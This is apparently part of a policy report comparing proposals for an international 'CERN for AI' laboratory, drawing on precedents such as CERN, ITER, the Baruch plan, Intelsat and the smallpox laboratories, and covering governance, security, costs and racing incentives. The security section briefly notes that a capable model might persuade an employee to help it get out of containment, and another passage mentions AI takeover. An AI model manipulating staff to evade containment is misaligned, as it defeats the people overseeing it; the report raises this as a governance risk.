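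Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, also see verification as a way to widen cooperation between the two countries, and look for lessons in their past cooperation. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI development would do more good than harm. They still want the US government to speed up work on verification technology now, because the tools might not be ready if it waited until it wanted an agreement.

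Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject such agreements altogether in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*. They point out that AI could greatly increase a state's power, which is why the United States and China are investing so heavily in it. The same prospect would make cheating more tempting. Washington and Beijing could start by agreeing to declare training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and testing the inspection methods on a few civilian data centres, which would limit how much they had to take on trust. A violation would then harm the other side much less than a violation of a ban on building the most powerful systems.

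## How a joint laboratory could be organised

CIGI's third tier depends on a joint laboratory. Supporters often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, but they use the name for institutions with very different powers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, notes that the proposals differ on how far the project would replace private AI development, how it would build on existing companies, in what order it would proceed and how it would commercialise its inventions. He is not sure he wants to keep using the term "CERN for AI".

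### What a "CERN for AI" might do

The least demanding form of joint laboratory would do only safety research. Frazier (2024), in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, argues that research should come before regulation while the technology is at an early stage, and that an international research body has the best chance of detecting AI's risks. Such a body would need money and access to companies' models, but no company would have to stop its work.

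A laboratory could also be a shared facility for researchers who cannot afford enough computing power. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* (2022) proposes a Multilateral AI Research Institute at an established academic institution. It would have its own laboratory and also help researchers from different countries work together. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes a mix of safety research, shared computing and negotiated access to companies' most advanced models.

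Other proposals would have a public laboratory build frontier systems alongside companies. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls for an "Airbus for AI", which would train open-source base models and give them away. According to Public AI (2025), the idea comes from a policy brief by Joshua Tan and colleagues and is meant for countries that cannot reach the frontier alone, such as Canada, Japan and South Korea. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European project, partly so that hospitals and manufacturers have systems they can trust. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) also calls for countries to develop advanced AI together. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one.

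Tier three requires much more, because its laboratory would have the exclusive right to build a class of systems. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose a similar monopoly on advanced AI in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. So do the plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.

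"CERN for AI" is a misleading name for a tier-three laboratory because CERN has no monopoly. Anyone may build a particle accelerator, and the United States ran a rival collider near Chicago until 2011.

### CERN

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 because particle accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. CERN now has 25 members and spends roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year. Members pay in proportion to national income, so Germany contributes about a fifth of the total. Each country sends two delegates to the council, one for its government and one for its scientists, but still has only one vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds.

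CERN's members approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers helped to design and build it, and it produced its first collisions in 2009. Three years later, physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson. Belfield finds CERN's growth instructive because its members decided on each new machine separately and did not have to commit to the largest one at the start.

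CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A laboratory for dangerous AI could not publish everything, and governments would want its results for military use. It would also cost far more than CERN. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced that their Stargate project would put $100 billion into American data centres, roughly 60 times what CERN spends in a year.

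### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the agreement to build it in 2006. The EU pays five elevenths of the construction cost, about 45%, and the other six pay one eleventh each.

ITER's members deliver about 90% of their contributions as components instead of cash. Their own industries get the contracts and learn how to build a fusion reactor, which makes the project easier to defend at home. But a problem in one country can delay the whole machine, and managers cannot simply move the order to a better supplier. In 2022 ITER reported that sections of the reactor's vacuum vessel did not match closely enough to be welded together. Engineers later had to remove a section they had already installed.

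ITER's members originally expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and switch the reactor on in 2016. In July 2024, its managers presented a schedule that would start research in 2034 and begin fusion with the full fuel mixture in 2039. They also asked for €5 billion on top of a cost that already exceeded €20 billion. Nobody knows the exact total, because members do not have to report what their components cost.

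An AI laboratory that opened 18 years late would be useless, but it could probably avoid delays on that scale, since Chatham House notes that operators can add chips and servers in modules, much faster than physicists can build an accelerator. Founders would still be tempted by contributions in kind, because the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea have chip industries, Britain and Canada have researchers, and Canada, France and Scandinavia have cheap electricity. If members paid in cash instead, the laboratory could buy from whichever supplier could deliver first.

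ITER has kept rivals working together. Russia continued to deliver components after it invaded Ukraine in 2022, whereas CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024. However, ITER could hardly do without its Russian components, and fusion research has fewer immediate military uses than frontier AI.

### The Atomic Development Authority

The closest precedent for CIGI's tiers is a plan for controlling nuclear work that never took effect. In March 1946, a group of advisers to the US government, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, divided nuclear work into "dangerous" and "safe" activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could have done safer work, such as research with small reactors, under the authority's licence.

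The advisers did not think inspections alone would work. If only the authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and nobody would have to prove what its owner intended. They also thought scientists who did advanced work themselves would be better at recognising a secret project than inspectors who only watched others. Both arguments apply to a tier-three laboratory. Its monopoly would make any outside training run above the limit illegal whatever its purpose, and its staff would know what a dangerous project looked like.

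In June 1946, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised plan to the United Nations. He insisted that no country should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted all bombs destroyed first, within three months of a treaty taking effect, and it refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union was already developing its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

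The plan might have failed on any terms, since Stalin wanted a bomb and neither side trusted the other. But the dispute about timing would probably recur with AI. The leading country would want to keep its best models until its rivals had accepted inspections, while the rivals would not want to open their data centres to a country that still had the advantage.

### Intelsat

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, gave its largest investor control at the start and reduced that control later. In August 1964, 11 countries signed interim agreements that tied votes to ownership. The US share of 61% belonged to Comsat, a private company created by Congress. Western European countries had 30.5%, and Canada, Australia and Japan shared the remaining 8.5%. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, so Comsat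 could block any decision but not make important ones alone.

The first satellite, which Comsat had already ordered, was in orbit less than eight months later. Under a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973, each member's share depended on how much it used the system, and no member could cast more than 40% of the votes. Intelsat grew to more than 140 members and became a private company in 2001.

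Intelsat's interim agreements let countries begin without settling every question of control, and the United States accepted a smaller role once the system was working. However, an American government might be much less willing to give up control of advanced AI than of telephone and television links. The Soviet Union and its allies also set up a competing organisation in 1971, so Intelsat did not have a complete monopoly.

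### The smallpox laboratories

Countries already confine one kind of dangerous research to designated sites. After smallpox virus escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, in 1978 and killed a woman, countries destroyed their samples or sent them to a few secure laboratories. Since the 1980s, the World Health Organization (WHO) has authorised only two sites to keep the virus. The US site is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta, and the Russian site has been the Vector institute in Siberia since 1994.

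Each country owns and pays for its own laboratory. An international committee reviews proposed experiments, and WHO teams have inspected the sites about every two years. Scientists there have used live virus to test drugs and vaccines, and neither laboratory is known to have caused an infection. The WHO's member states have discussed destroying the remaining samples since the 1990s but have repeatedly postponed a decision.

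The arrangement has weaknesses. In 2014, workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington. Ken Alibek, a senior Soviet weapons scientist who defected, said that the Soviet Union had secretly developed smallpox as a weapon while publicly supporting eradication, and that Vector took part. The WHO cannot force either host to accept its decisions, and the United States left the organisation in January 2026.

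Governments found it easy to give up smallpox samples because the virus had almost no commercial or scientific value to most of them, whereas frontier AI is worth a great deal of money. In both cases, though, a laboratory that keeps the last samples or the only copy of a model cannot stop outsiders from making their own once they know how. In 2018, Canadian scientists reported that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA they ordered by mail for about $100,000.

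### The AI proposals compared

The main AI proposals differ most in who would be in charge and what other developers could still do.

| Proposal | Work | Members | Money, site or control | Frontier AI elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGI, by Cass-Beggs and colleagues | Builds and runs tier-three systems; safety research | A core group at first, eventually all states | Council authorises projects and sets priorities | Banned above the licensing limit |
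| MAGIC, by Hausenloy and colleagues | Builds advanced AI; safety research | States that sign | Members fund it together | Banned |
| Forethought | Builds AGI | Nine founders, later investors | Votes by investment; US has 52% | Members ban it |
| Belfield | Builds frontier AI | US and allies | Governments and companies pay; US decides | Legal, but the project gets the best chips |
| Goldstein and Salib | Builds frontier AI | US and China | Both governments pay | Legal, but the laboratory must stay ahead |
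| Stanford HAI | Research; helps scientists collaborate | Several countries | At an existing academic institution | Legal |
| Chatham House | Safety research; access to models | Several countries | CERN's one-country-one-vote system is a possible model | Legal |

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* gives a technical reason for a monopoly. A model may improve rapidly during training, so a regulator that examines only the finished model could be too late. Staff at a central facility could monitor the whole training process and stop it if they saw signs of dangerous abilities. This would require tests that work on partly trained models. Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how states would enforce the global moratorium their plan depends on.

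Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to put their AI investments into one laboratory and keep it ahead of every competitor. Two countries can use copies of the same model without taking anything from each other, and if both had the best model, neither could use it to dominate the other. Either government could promise to share its models, but it might secretly keep a better one. The joint laboratory would make one base model, adapt it separately for each country, and divide the computing power for running it about equally. The division matters because a country with a ten-thousandth of the other's computing power could run only a ten-thousandth as many copies. If a private company overtook the laboratory, though, the government that controlled the company would have the advantage.

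Belfield would leave China out of his project, again because of the risk of espionage. His preferred model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter jet, which the United States led and allies joined at three levels, depending on how much they paid. Those that paid more got earlier deliveries and more access to the technology. Belfield acknowledges that the programme became notorious for delays and rising costs. He would start with a pilot in which the partners order the next generation of AI chips in advance, train one model, and then decide whether to pay for a larger cluster. He estimates that by 2030 a frontier cluster could need 5 gigawatts of electricity and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

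### One site or several

A single site is cheaper to guard and makes training faster. Belfield cites an experiment in which a small model took 1.7 to 2.3 times as long to train across separate locations. But the host country could seize the site, cut off its electricity or refuse visas to foreign staff. A treaty can give a laboratory legal immunity, as CERN's agreements with Switzerland and France do, but immunity would not stop a government prepared to send soldiers.

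The planners of 1946 wanted to spread nuclear plants among countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would be warned and would have similar plants. Forethought's plan applies this reasoning to AI. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could disable the data centres. Hackers could target these switches, as they could target remote controls built into chips.

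Founders could also train models at one site and run them at several. This would keep training efficient and let members retain some access if the host turned against them. However, each additional site would need the same protection against theft.

The host country would need plenty of electricity, a stable government and enough security expertise to keep out foreign spies. Belfield would put his project in the United States for these reasons. A neutral country might be more acceptable to China, but it would probably need foreign help to protect the site and would still depend on other countries for chips.

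### Voting

A country that paid for half of the laboratory would be unlikely to accept CERN's rule of one vote per member. In a laboratory with 20 members, it would have 5% of the votes. If votes were exactly proportional to contributions, it could control every decision, and the other members would have little reason to join.

Forethought proposes a compromise. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights or which goals to train into it, would need two thirds of the votes and the approval of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could therefore block any major decision, as could any four of the other founders together.

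Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions and only consult its allies, because he thinks it would not risk being outvoted. The allies could still threaten to withdraw their money or chips. Goldstein and Salib do not say how the laboratory they propose would settle a disagreement between its two governments. If each government could veto any decision, either could block an urgent safety measure.

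A joint laboratory could make it easier to stop a project than to start one. For example, it might require two thirds of its members to approve a training run but let any three suspend the run for 30 days. Members could abuse that power to delay work they disliked, so the laboratory might limit how often they could use it.

### Staff and security

A laboratory that held the world's most dangerous models would be an obvious target for spies. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by RAND, an American research organisation, that without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights. RAND defines five levels of security, and only the top two are meant to protect against capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even level three.

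*Taking control* (2023) proposes that MAGIC have closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and regular attempts to find weaknesses. Belfield writes that officials might ask staff about their finances, drug use and sex lives, and restrict their travel. Staff would work in windowless rooms without their phones, and people with close family in a rival country might not be hired at all. Many leading researchers would prefer to stay at a private company. The rule about family would be unworkable in a US-China laboratory, since each government would regard much of the staff as having family in a rival country. The two governments would have to clear staff jointly and accept that each would learn from the other, which Goldstein and Salib consider an advantage.

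*A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025), a later CIGI paper, uses Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, which handle the most dangerous pathogens, as precedents for operating rules and decision-making. Staff in many of these laboratories wear suits with their own air supply, and they sterilise waste before it leaves the building. An AI laboratory could keep a dangerous model on a network with no outside connection and check any file before releasing it. But a text file can contain a harmful idea that no filter recognises, and a capable model might persuade an employee to help it. The paper also covers how the laboratory should respond if its work created a global security threat.

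Secrecy can also be dangerous. Belfield points out that it contributed to false American fears during the Cold War that the Soviet Union had more bombers and missiles. He recommends protection for whistleblowers, open debate inside the project, and oversight by legislatures and courts. An international laboratory would need to decide which country's courts would oversee it, since its legal immunity might otherwise leave employees with nowhere to complain.

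### Custody of the weights

CIGI would let a tier-three model run only inside the joint laboratory, for purposes that advance shared global priorities. A hospital could not install it, though the laboratory could presumably use it to search for new drugs and publish the results. This restriction offers the most protection, but members would have to trust the laboratory to use the model fairly.

Belfield considers two less restrictive options. Users in member countries could send requests to the model over a network while the weights stayed in one place. Alternatively, the laboratory could transfer the weights to a licensed organisation in each country, which could adapt the model to local needs. He compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and sends the fuel to power stations, although weights, unlike fuel, are easy to copy in secret.

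Forethought suggests encrypting the weights and dividing them among the founders, "if technically feasible", so that nobody could use them unless two thirds agreed. A mathematical technique called secret sharing could split the encryption key into nine pieces, any six of which would be enough to reconstruct it, while fewer would reveal nothing about it. This would protect stored weights well. However, computers would normally have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and the country hosting those computers might be able to extract them.

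### Results and the role of companies

Members would also need to agree on who benefits from the laboratory's discoveries. CERN publishes its findings, ITER's members share the inventions they need for fusion, and Intelsat paid its investors a return. MAGIC would distribute benefits equitably among its members, but that could mean equal shares for each country or for each person.

Forethought's proposal would reserve 10% of the project's equity for countries that agree not to train frontier models, with half divided equally and half according to population. If 190 countries qualified, one with 1% of their combined population would own about 0.076% of the project and receive about $76 million from a profit of $100 billion. That would matter to a small, poor country but would be a modest reward for a large one that could otherwise develop its own frontier models.

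The laboratory would struggle without the existing AI companies, which have most of the experienced staff. Belfield thinks buying the companies would cost governments trillions of dollars and seizing them would lead to long legal battles. He and Forethought would instead hire companies to do the work. Chatham House would leave frontier development with the companies and negotiate access to their models, although it worries that safety researchers in a separate institution would know less about what happens inside the companies.

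Belfield would encourage companies to join the partnership without banning their own frontier projects. Chipmakers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first and to other companies later. Companies would have no such choice under CIGI's scheme, and the council would need a plan for models that companies had already trained above the licensing limit.

A contractor would learn valuable methods at public expense and might use them in its own products. Its managers could also press the laboratory to approve risky projects that suited their business. Intelsat had a similar problem because Comsat was both its largest owner and its manager. During the 1970s, the members replaced Comsat with the organisation's own management. An AI laboratory could set a date for the same change in its first contract and require the contractor to train the people who would take over.

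## The case for and against restricting the riskiest work to a joint laboratory

An exclusive joint laboratory would move the most dangerous AI work from the companies that now do it to a new institution. Supporters think competition makes those companies careless. Opponents worry more about what the laboratory might do with its monopoly. The two sides also disagree about the alternative to the laboratory, which could be several regulated companies, a project run by one government, or a complete halt.

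### Racing and monopoly

A company that pauses alone to study a worrying model can lose customers and staff to its rivals. A laboratory without rivals could pause more easily. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable once AI systems are speeding up AI research. *Taking control* makes a similar argument for MAGIC, but relies on a global cap on training compute to keep competitors from catching up.

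An invented example shows how much a monopoly might reduce the risk. Suppose racing raises each of five companies' yearly chance of losing control of a certain kind of model from 1% to 2%. If their accidents are independent, the chance that at least one company loses control in a given year is 9.6%. A single laboratory that worked carefully would have a 1% chance.

The laboratory would lose this advantage if having no rivals made it careless. When several companies build similar models, one can discover a flaw that another missed or show that a safer method works. Customers also find problems. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that some of a model's abilities become apparent only after a million people have used it. A tier-three model would never have that many users. Supporters could reply that releasing a model to a million people is a dangerous way to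 discover that it can design a pathogen, but the laboratory would still need another way to find out.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests appointing internal critics, with auditors examining how the project manages risk and a separate team estimating the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. That team would be easier to ignore if it reported to the laboratory's director rather than to CIGI's council. Hausenloy and colleagues also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. They concede that varied research groups would probably make faster progress on safety than one central group, but a network would be harder to secure and control.

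A monopoly also ends racing only among the countries that accept it. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers what would happen if Western countries merged their efforts without China. China might speed up its own work, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan, which makes most advanced chips. The Western project might also be less willing to pause, because its founders would have justified it as a way to beat China. These objections apply to Belfield's alliance and to any version of Forethought's international project that China did not join, but they are much weaker against a laboratory that includes both the United States and China.

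*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that rival countries could build up a shared laboratory gradually, each increasing its investment after the other did. This would limit what either could lose if the other withdrew. But both countries would keep their own frontier projects while their contributions were small, so the race would continue during the laboratory's early years.

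### Security and the spread of knowledge

Five companies doing the riskiest work each need their own guards, secure networks and background checks. A joint laboratory could spend the same money on a single set of protections, with help from its members' intelligence agencies. There would also be fewer places from which thieves could steal the model weights.

Forethought doubts that merging AI projects would clearly improve security. A single project might have fewer systems but just as many components to protect. If three companies with 100 researchers each became one laboratory with 1,000, spies would have more people to bribe or threaten, and a successful theft would be worth more. Governments could also give several companies the same protection without merging them.

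Hausenloy and colleagues point out that the United States kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret during the Second World War even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

In a laboratory with rival members, some leaks would be deliberate. Ho and colleagues warn that researchers with access to a model could copy its weights, train an imitation on its answers, or learn enough about its design to reproduce it. Goldstein and Salib count such leaks between American and Chinese researchers as an advantage. That advantage holds only while both countries remain members, because a country that left would keep what its scientists had learned and could use it to start a secret project.

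The laboratory could limit what it shares. Hausenloy and colleagues would let many countries join the ban on outside development but admit only a few to the most advanced research. A comment on the forum post *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* adds that membership might slow the spread of the technology, since countries with a share in the project would have less reason to build their own frontier models and perhaps publish them. That effect depends on whether members outside the inner group believe they will get their share. They would have to rely mostly on trust, because they would have given up their own research and could not see the laboratory's.

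### Public purpose and concentrated power

A company has little reason to develop a vaccine for people who cannot pay for it, or to give its competitors a good safety test. Chatham House says a publicly funded laboratory could provide public goods, including safety benchmarks, auditing tools and data sets for finding harmful biases. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to begin with scientific discoveries, such as medical treatments, because it could share the information with every member at almost no extra cost.

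Sharing results does not guarantee that people benefit. Ho and colleagues note that poorer countries often need education, infrastructure and local businesses before they can make much use of AI. They doubt that a shared AI project would help those countries more than other kinds of development aid.

The same laboratory would hold enormous power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* says a CERN for AI could be one of the most radical expansions ever of international organisations' power. In the worst case, an oppressive government could take it over and monopolise the technology. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that having several projects could greatly reduce this danger. Forethought's study of a single Western project finds the overall effect very unclear, but its tentative guess is that merging projects would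 be bad because it would concentrate power.

Supporters reply that a few companies already have this power. Belfield would eventually give his alliance most or all of the newest chips, which he says might reduce the number of frontier projects from about four to one, and he accepts that this would concentrate power further. Four companies can compete for customers and employees, and a government can use one to check another's claims. But all four might answer to the same government in an emergency, whereas a joint laboratory would answer to several.

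Forethought supports an international project but doubts a Western merger. It compares the international project with one run by the United States alone, and argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to turn authoritarian than any single member, because each would demand protection from the others. It still lists concentrated power among its main reasons for doubting that such a project would be better than well-regulated companies. The nine founding countries have about 9% of the world's population but would own 67% of the project.

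In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes spreading ownership without creating a new laboratory. Companies would keep developing AI under government regulation, and people and governments around the world would buy their shares. Bostrom compares how unequal ownership would be using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. If the United States nationalised AI and every American had an equal stake, the global figure would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2% of humanity. Share ownership is slightly less unequal, at roughly 0.90 to 0.92.

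The difference is small, and both figures are close to the maximum. A laboratory that divided its profits equally among all people would do far better on this measure. Bostrom doubts that powerful governments and investors would agree to such an equal division. He also trusts established property law more than rules that diplomats would have to invent for one project. But shareholders generally want the company to earn money, so wider ownership would do little to slow a race between companies.

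A time limit could reduce the danger of a permanent monopoly. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends giving the first AGI project an explicitly temporary constitution, and the draft treaty in Forethought's plan requires a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But the project's leaders would negotiate that settlement after gaining control of the most powerful technology in the world.

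### Time for safety and the speed of decisions

Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to begin with systems about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe, rather than build powerful models as fast as it can. It would move on to slightly more capable systems only if it succeeded, and otherwise stop and wait for a breakthrough. They admit that there is little evidence yet for the safer designs they have in mind, and that these might perform worse than ordinary models. If so, customers in a competitive market would probably choose the ordinary models.

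Safety research can also produce dangerous knowledge. For example, MAGIC might find a way to get the same performance from a smaller model, which would be easier to understand. A company that applied that method to the largest existing models could make them much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore want MAGIC to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member countries. This would make it harder for outsiders to check the quality of the research.

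Forethought's proposed project would begin by funding training runs perhaps three to ten times as large as companies would otherwise attempt, to gain a big enough lead that it could slow down later. Forethought acknowledges that this would accelerate AI but would gladly accept earlier AGI in return for more control over its development.

The size of that sacrifice depends on how fast training runs are already growing. If the largest run normally grew fourfold each year, a threefold jump would bring development forward by about ten months and a tenfold jump by about 20 months. The project would then have to pause for longer than that to gain the world any time. Politicians who had just spent hundreds of billions of dollars to get ahead might not be willing to wait.

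A joint laboratory could react too slowly even if its staff were careful. Bostrom notes that international organisations are often slow and that none of them runs a frontier AI project. Belfield expects his proposed alliance to be more bureaucratic than private companies. Forethought's list of possible harms from bureaucracy includes falling behind competitors and incompetence that leads to an AI takeover.

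Delay does much less harm when the decision is whether to start a dangerous training run, because the world can usually wait for a new model. It does more harm when staff need permission to isolate a model that is behaving strangely, or when a competitor is about to finish a less safe one. The laboratory's operators could have authority to stop work immediately, and the council could decide later whether to resume. But if the laboratory had to keep ahead of secret projects or non-members, it would face pressure to approve new runs quickly. The time it had for safety would therefore depend on how well the ban worked elsewhere.

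### Could governments afford it?

In spring 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centres, chips and other long-term assets, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported. This is more than 400 times CERN's annual budget of about 1.3 billion Swiss francs and about 80 times the European Space Agency's 2025 budget of €7.7 billion. Governments have never paid for an international scientific project on this scale.

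The comparison overstates what a laboratory would need, because the companies also use these assets to sell customers AI models, online storage and ordinary computing. If a tenth of the spending went towards developing frontier models, that would be about $73 billion, still more than 40 times CERN's budget. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if recent trends continue, and thinks governments might struggle politically to put that much into one project.

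If a joint laboratory cost $200 billion a year, the nine founding countries in Forethought's plan would pay $134 billion, in proportion to their 67% ownership. That is about 0.3% of their combined annual output of roughly $50 trillion, a much smaller share than most of them spend on their armed forces. The United States, with 52% ownership, would pay $104 billion, or about four times NASA's budget. Wealthy countries could justify spending this much if they regarded AI as a matter of national survival, but probably not if they saw it as a research programme.

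Governments could also reduce some costs that companies cannot. Forethought suggests that they promise to buy large numbers of chips in advance, commission power stations and waive planning restrictions. The laboratory could rent existing data centres too, although these might not meet its security requirements.

### Pay, recruitment and compensation

Goldstein and Salib say the laboratory they propose would need to offer the highest pay, the most impressive colleagues and the best equipment. Paying 2,000 researchers an average of $5 million a year would cost $10 billion, or 5% of a $200 billion budget. Governments might find it harder to justify these salaries than to pay them, because many of the staff would earn more than any head of government.

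An exclusive laboratory would have an advantage over other public employers in recruiting researchers. Chatham House warns that researchers may avoid a public institution that lacks the most capable systems, but under tier three only the laboratory would have them. Forethought also thinks some Americans who would not work for a project controlled by their own government might join an international one and accept strict security more readily there.

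The conditions could still drive people away. Hausenloy and colleagues propose threatening staff with prison for revealing secrets and banning them from similar work after they leave. A researcher who quarrelled with managers could have nowhere else to work in the field. This would make recruitment more expensive and might discourage staff from raising safety concerns. The laboratory could pay former employees while they were barred from working elsewhere, as some investment firms do.

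Companies would want compensation too, and how much they could claim would depend on where governments set the limit on licensed development. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had already used about 20 times that much compute to train GPT-4. A cap that low would have stopped companies from training replacements for products they were already selling. A limit above existing models would block only future products, whose value nobody could know.

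*Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, a campaigner's proposal, would compensate companies with shares of the laboratory's revenue and long-term contracts to supply it. Forethought would let companies buy non-voting equity. Both arrangements would make the companies less hostile, but also give them a reason to press for more models and wider sales. A fixed payment would avoid that incentive. It would be easier to negotiate before companies trained models above the limit, because afterwards they could demand the full value of those models.

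### When would the leading country join?

A simple model shows why the country in front might refuse. The figures are illustrative. The leader compares two choices, and values the whole benefit of advanced AI at 1. If it joins, it receives a share *s* of that benefit, provided the joint project avoids catastrophe. If it races, it has a chance *p* of winning everything, provided the race does not end in catastrophe. It joins if

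s(1 − r<sub>J</sub>) > p(1 − r<sub>R</sub>),

where r<sub>J</sub> is the risk of catastrophe in the joint project and r<sub>R</sub> is the risk in the race.

Suppose the leader would get half the benefits of a joint project (s = 0.5), has a 70% chance of winning a race (p = 0.7), and thinks the joint project has a 2% risk of catastrophe (r<sub>J</sub> = 0.02). Joining is worth 0.5 × 0.98 = 0.49. If the race has a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, so the leader stays out. If the race has a 35% risk, racing is worth 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.455, so the leader joins. With these numbers, joining is the better choice whenever the race's risk is above 30%.

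| Leader's chance of winning | Race risk above which it joins |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 46% |

A country that is further ahead must therefore believe the race is much more dangerous before it will join. This suggests negotiating early, while neither side is sure of winning.

An unequal split could also persuade the leader to join. If the race carried a 10% risk of destroying everything, the leader would gain by joining for a little over 64% of the benefits. Its rival, with a 30% chance of winning the race, would gain by joining for more than about 28%. These shares total about 92%, so both countries can be better off, because the joint project is less likely than the race to destroy everything. But military power and control over what the laboratory builds are harder to divide than money.

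The model leaves out a great deal:

- It treats catastrophe as no worse than losing the race. If the leader valued catastrophe at −1 instead of 0, it would join at a race risk of about 14%.
- It assumes the loser gets nothing, although a country that came second might still have very useful AI.
- It gives both choices the same total benefit, although the joint project might take longer or cost more.
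- It ignores cheating, other countries that might enter the race, and companies that might lobby against joining.
- It assumes the leader knows the risks. A government whose advisers put the race risk at 5% would stay out even if the true figure were 40%.

The members might also disagree about what the AI should do. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017) points out that two countries may prefer to build separate systems if they cannot agree on how a shared one should behave, and calls for research on designs that suit joint ownership. Goldstein and Salib suggest adapting the model separately for each country. That could settle disagreements about political speech, but not about whether to train the model to plan cyberattacks.

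### Less exclusive options

Governments could get some of the same benefits without a monopoly.

| Option | Who could build the riskiest systems? | Effect on racing | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive joint laboratory | The laboratory | Ends it among members | Concentrated power; very high cost |
| Safety-only laboratory | Companies | Little direct effect | Depends on companies for access |
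| Shared testing facility | Companies | Little, unless a failed test stops a release | May find dangers only after training |
| Strict licensing | A few licensed companies | Reduces it if regulators can stop them all | Companies still profit from speed |

A safety-only laboratory would not have to match the companies' spending. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the building and other equipment, CERN's annual budget would buy about 32,000 chips. That many could train a model using 10²⁶ FLOP in roughly 100 days. The laboratory could study models of that size on its own but would need companies' permission to examine larger ones.

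Ho and colleagues think much of this work could proceed with limited access. Researchers can develop tests by sending a model requests over a network, without seeing its weights. Studying how a model works internally requires the weights, but an older model may be good enough. Safety researchers could also hold joint appointments at the laboratory and a company, so the company would not lose their expertise. Even with these arrangements, a company could still ignore the laboratory's findings.

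A testing facility could compare models from many companies under the same conditions, which Chatham House thinks no single developer could do. Smaller countries could share its experts and equipment. But to test the most dangerous abilities, the facility might need copies of several companies' model weights, which would make it almost as attractive to thieves as an exclusive laboratory. Evaluators could avoid this by working inside each company's data centre.

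Chatham House also argues that some risks appear only when people use AI for a particular purpose. Neither kind of laboratory would replace the national regulators who supervise those uses.

Strict licensing comes closest to the exclusive laboratory. In the earlier example, racing doubled each company's risk from 1% to 2%. If a regulator could make all five companies pause together, none would fall behind by being careful, and each company's risk might return to 1%. The chance of at least one accident would then be 4.9%, compared with 9.6% in the race and 1% at the laboratory. Licensing would achieve more than half of the laboratory's reduction in risk, and the five companies could still check one another's work. The reduction would be smaller if they kept cutting corners in ways the regulator could not see.

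In this example, an exclusive laboratory is useful only if the highest risk governments will accept is between 1% and 4.9%. If they would accept 4.9%, they could license all five companies. If they would not accept even 1%, nobody should build the system, and it would belong in tier four. Realistic limits would be far lower, but tier three would still depend on some systems being too dangerous for several careful companies to build but safe enough for one careful laboratory. Nobody has shown how many such systems there will be.

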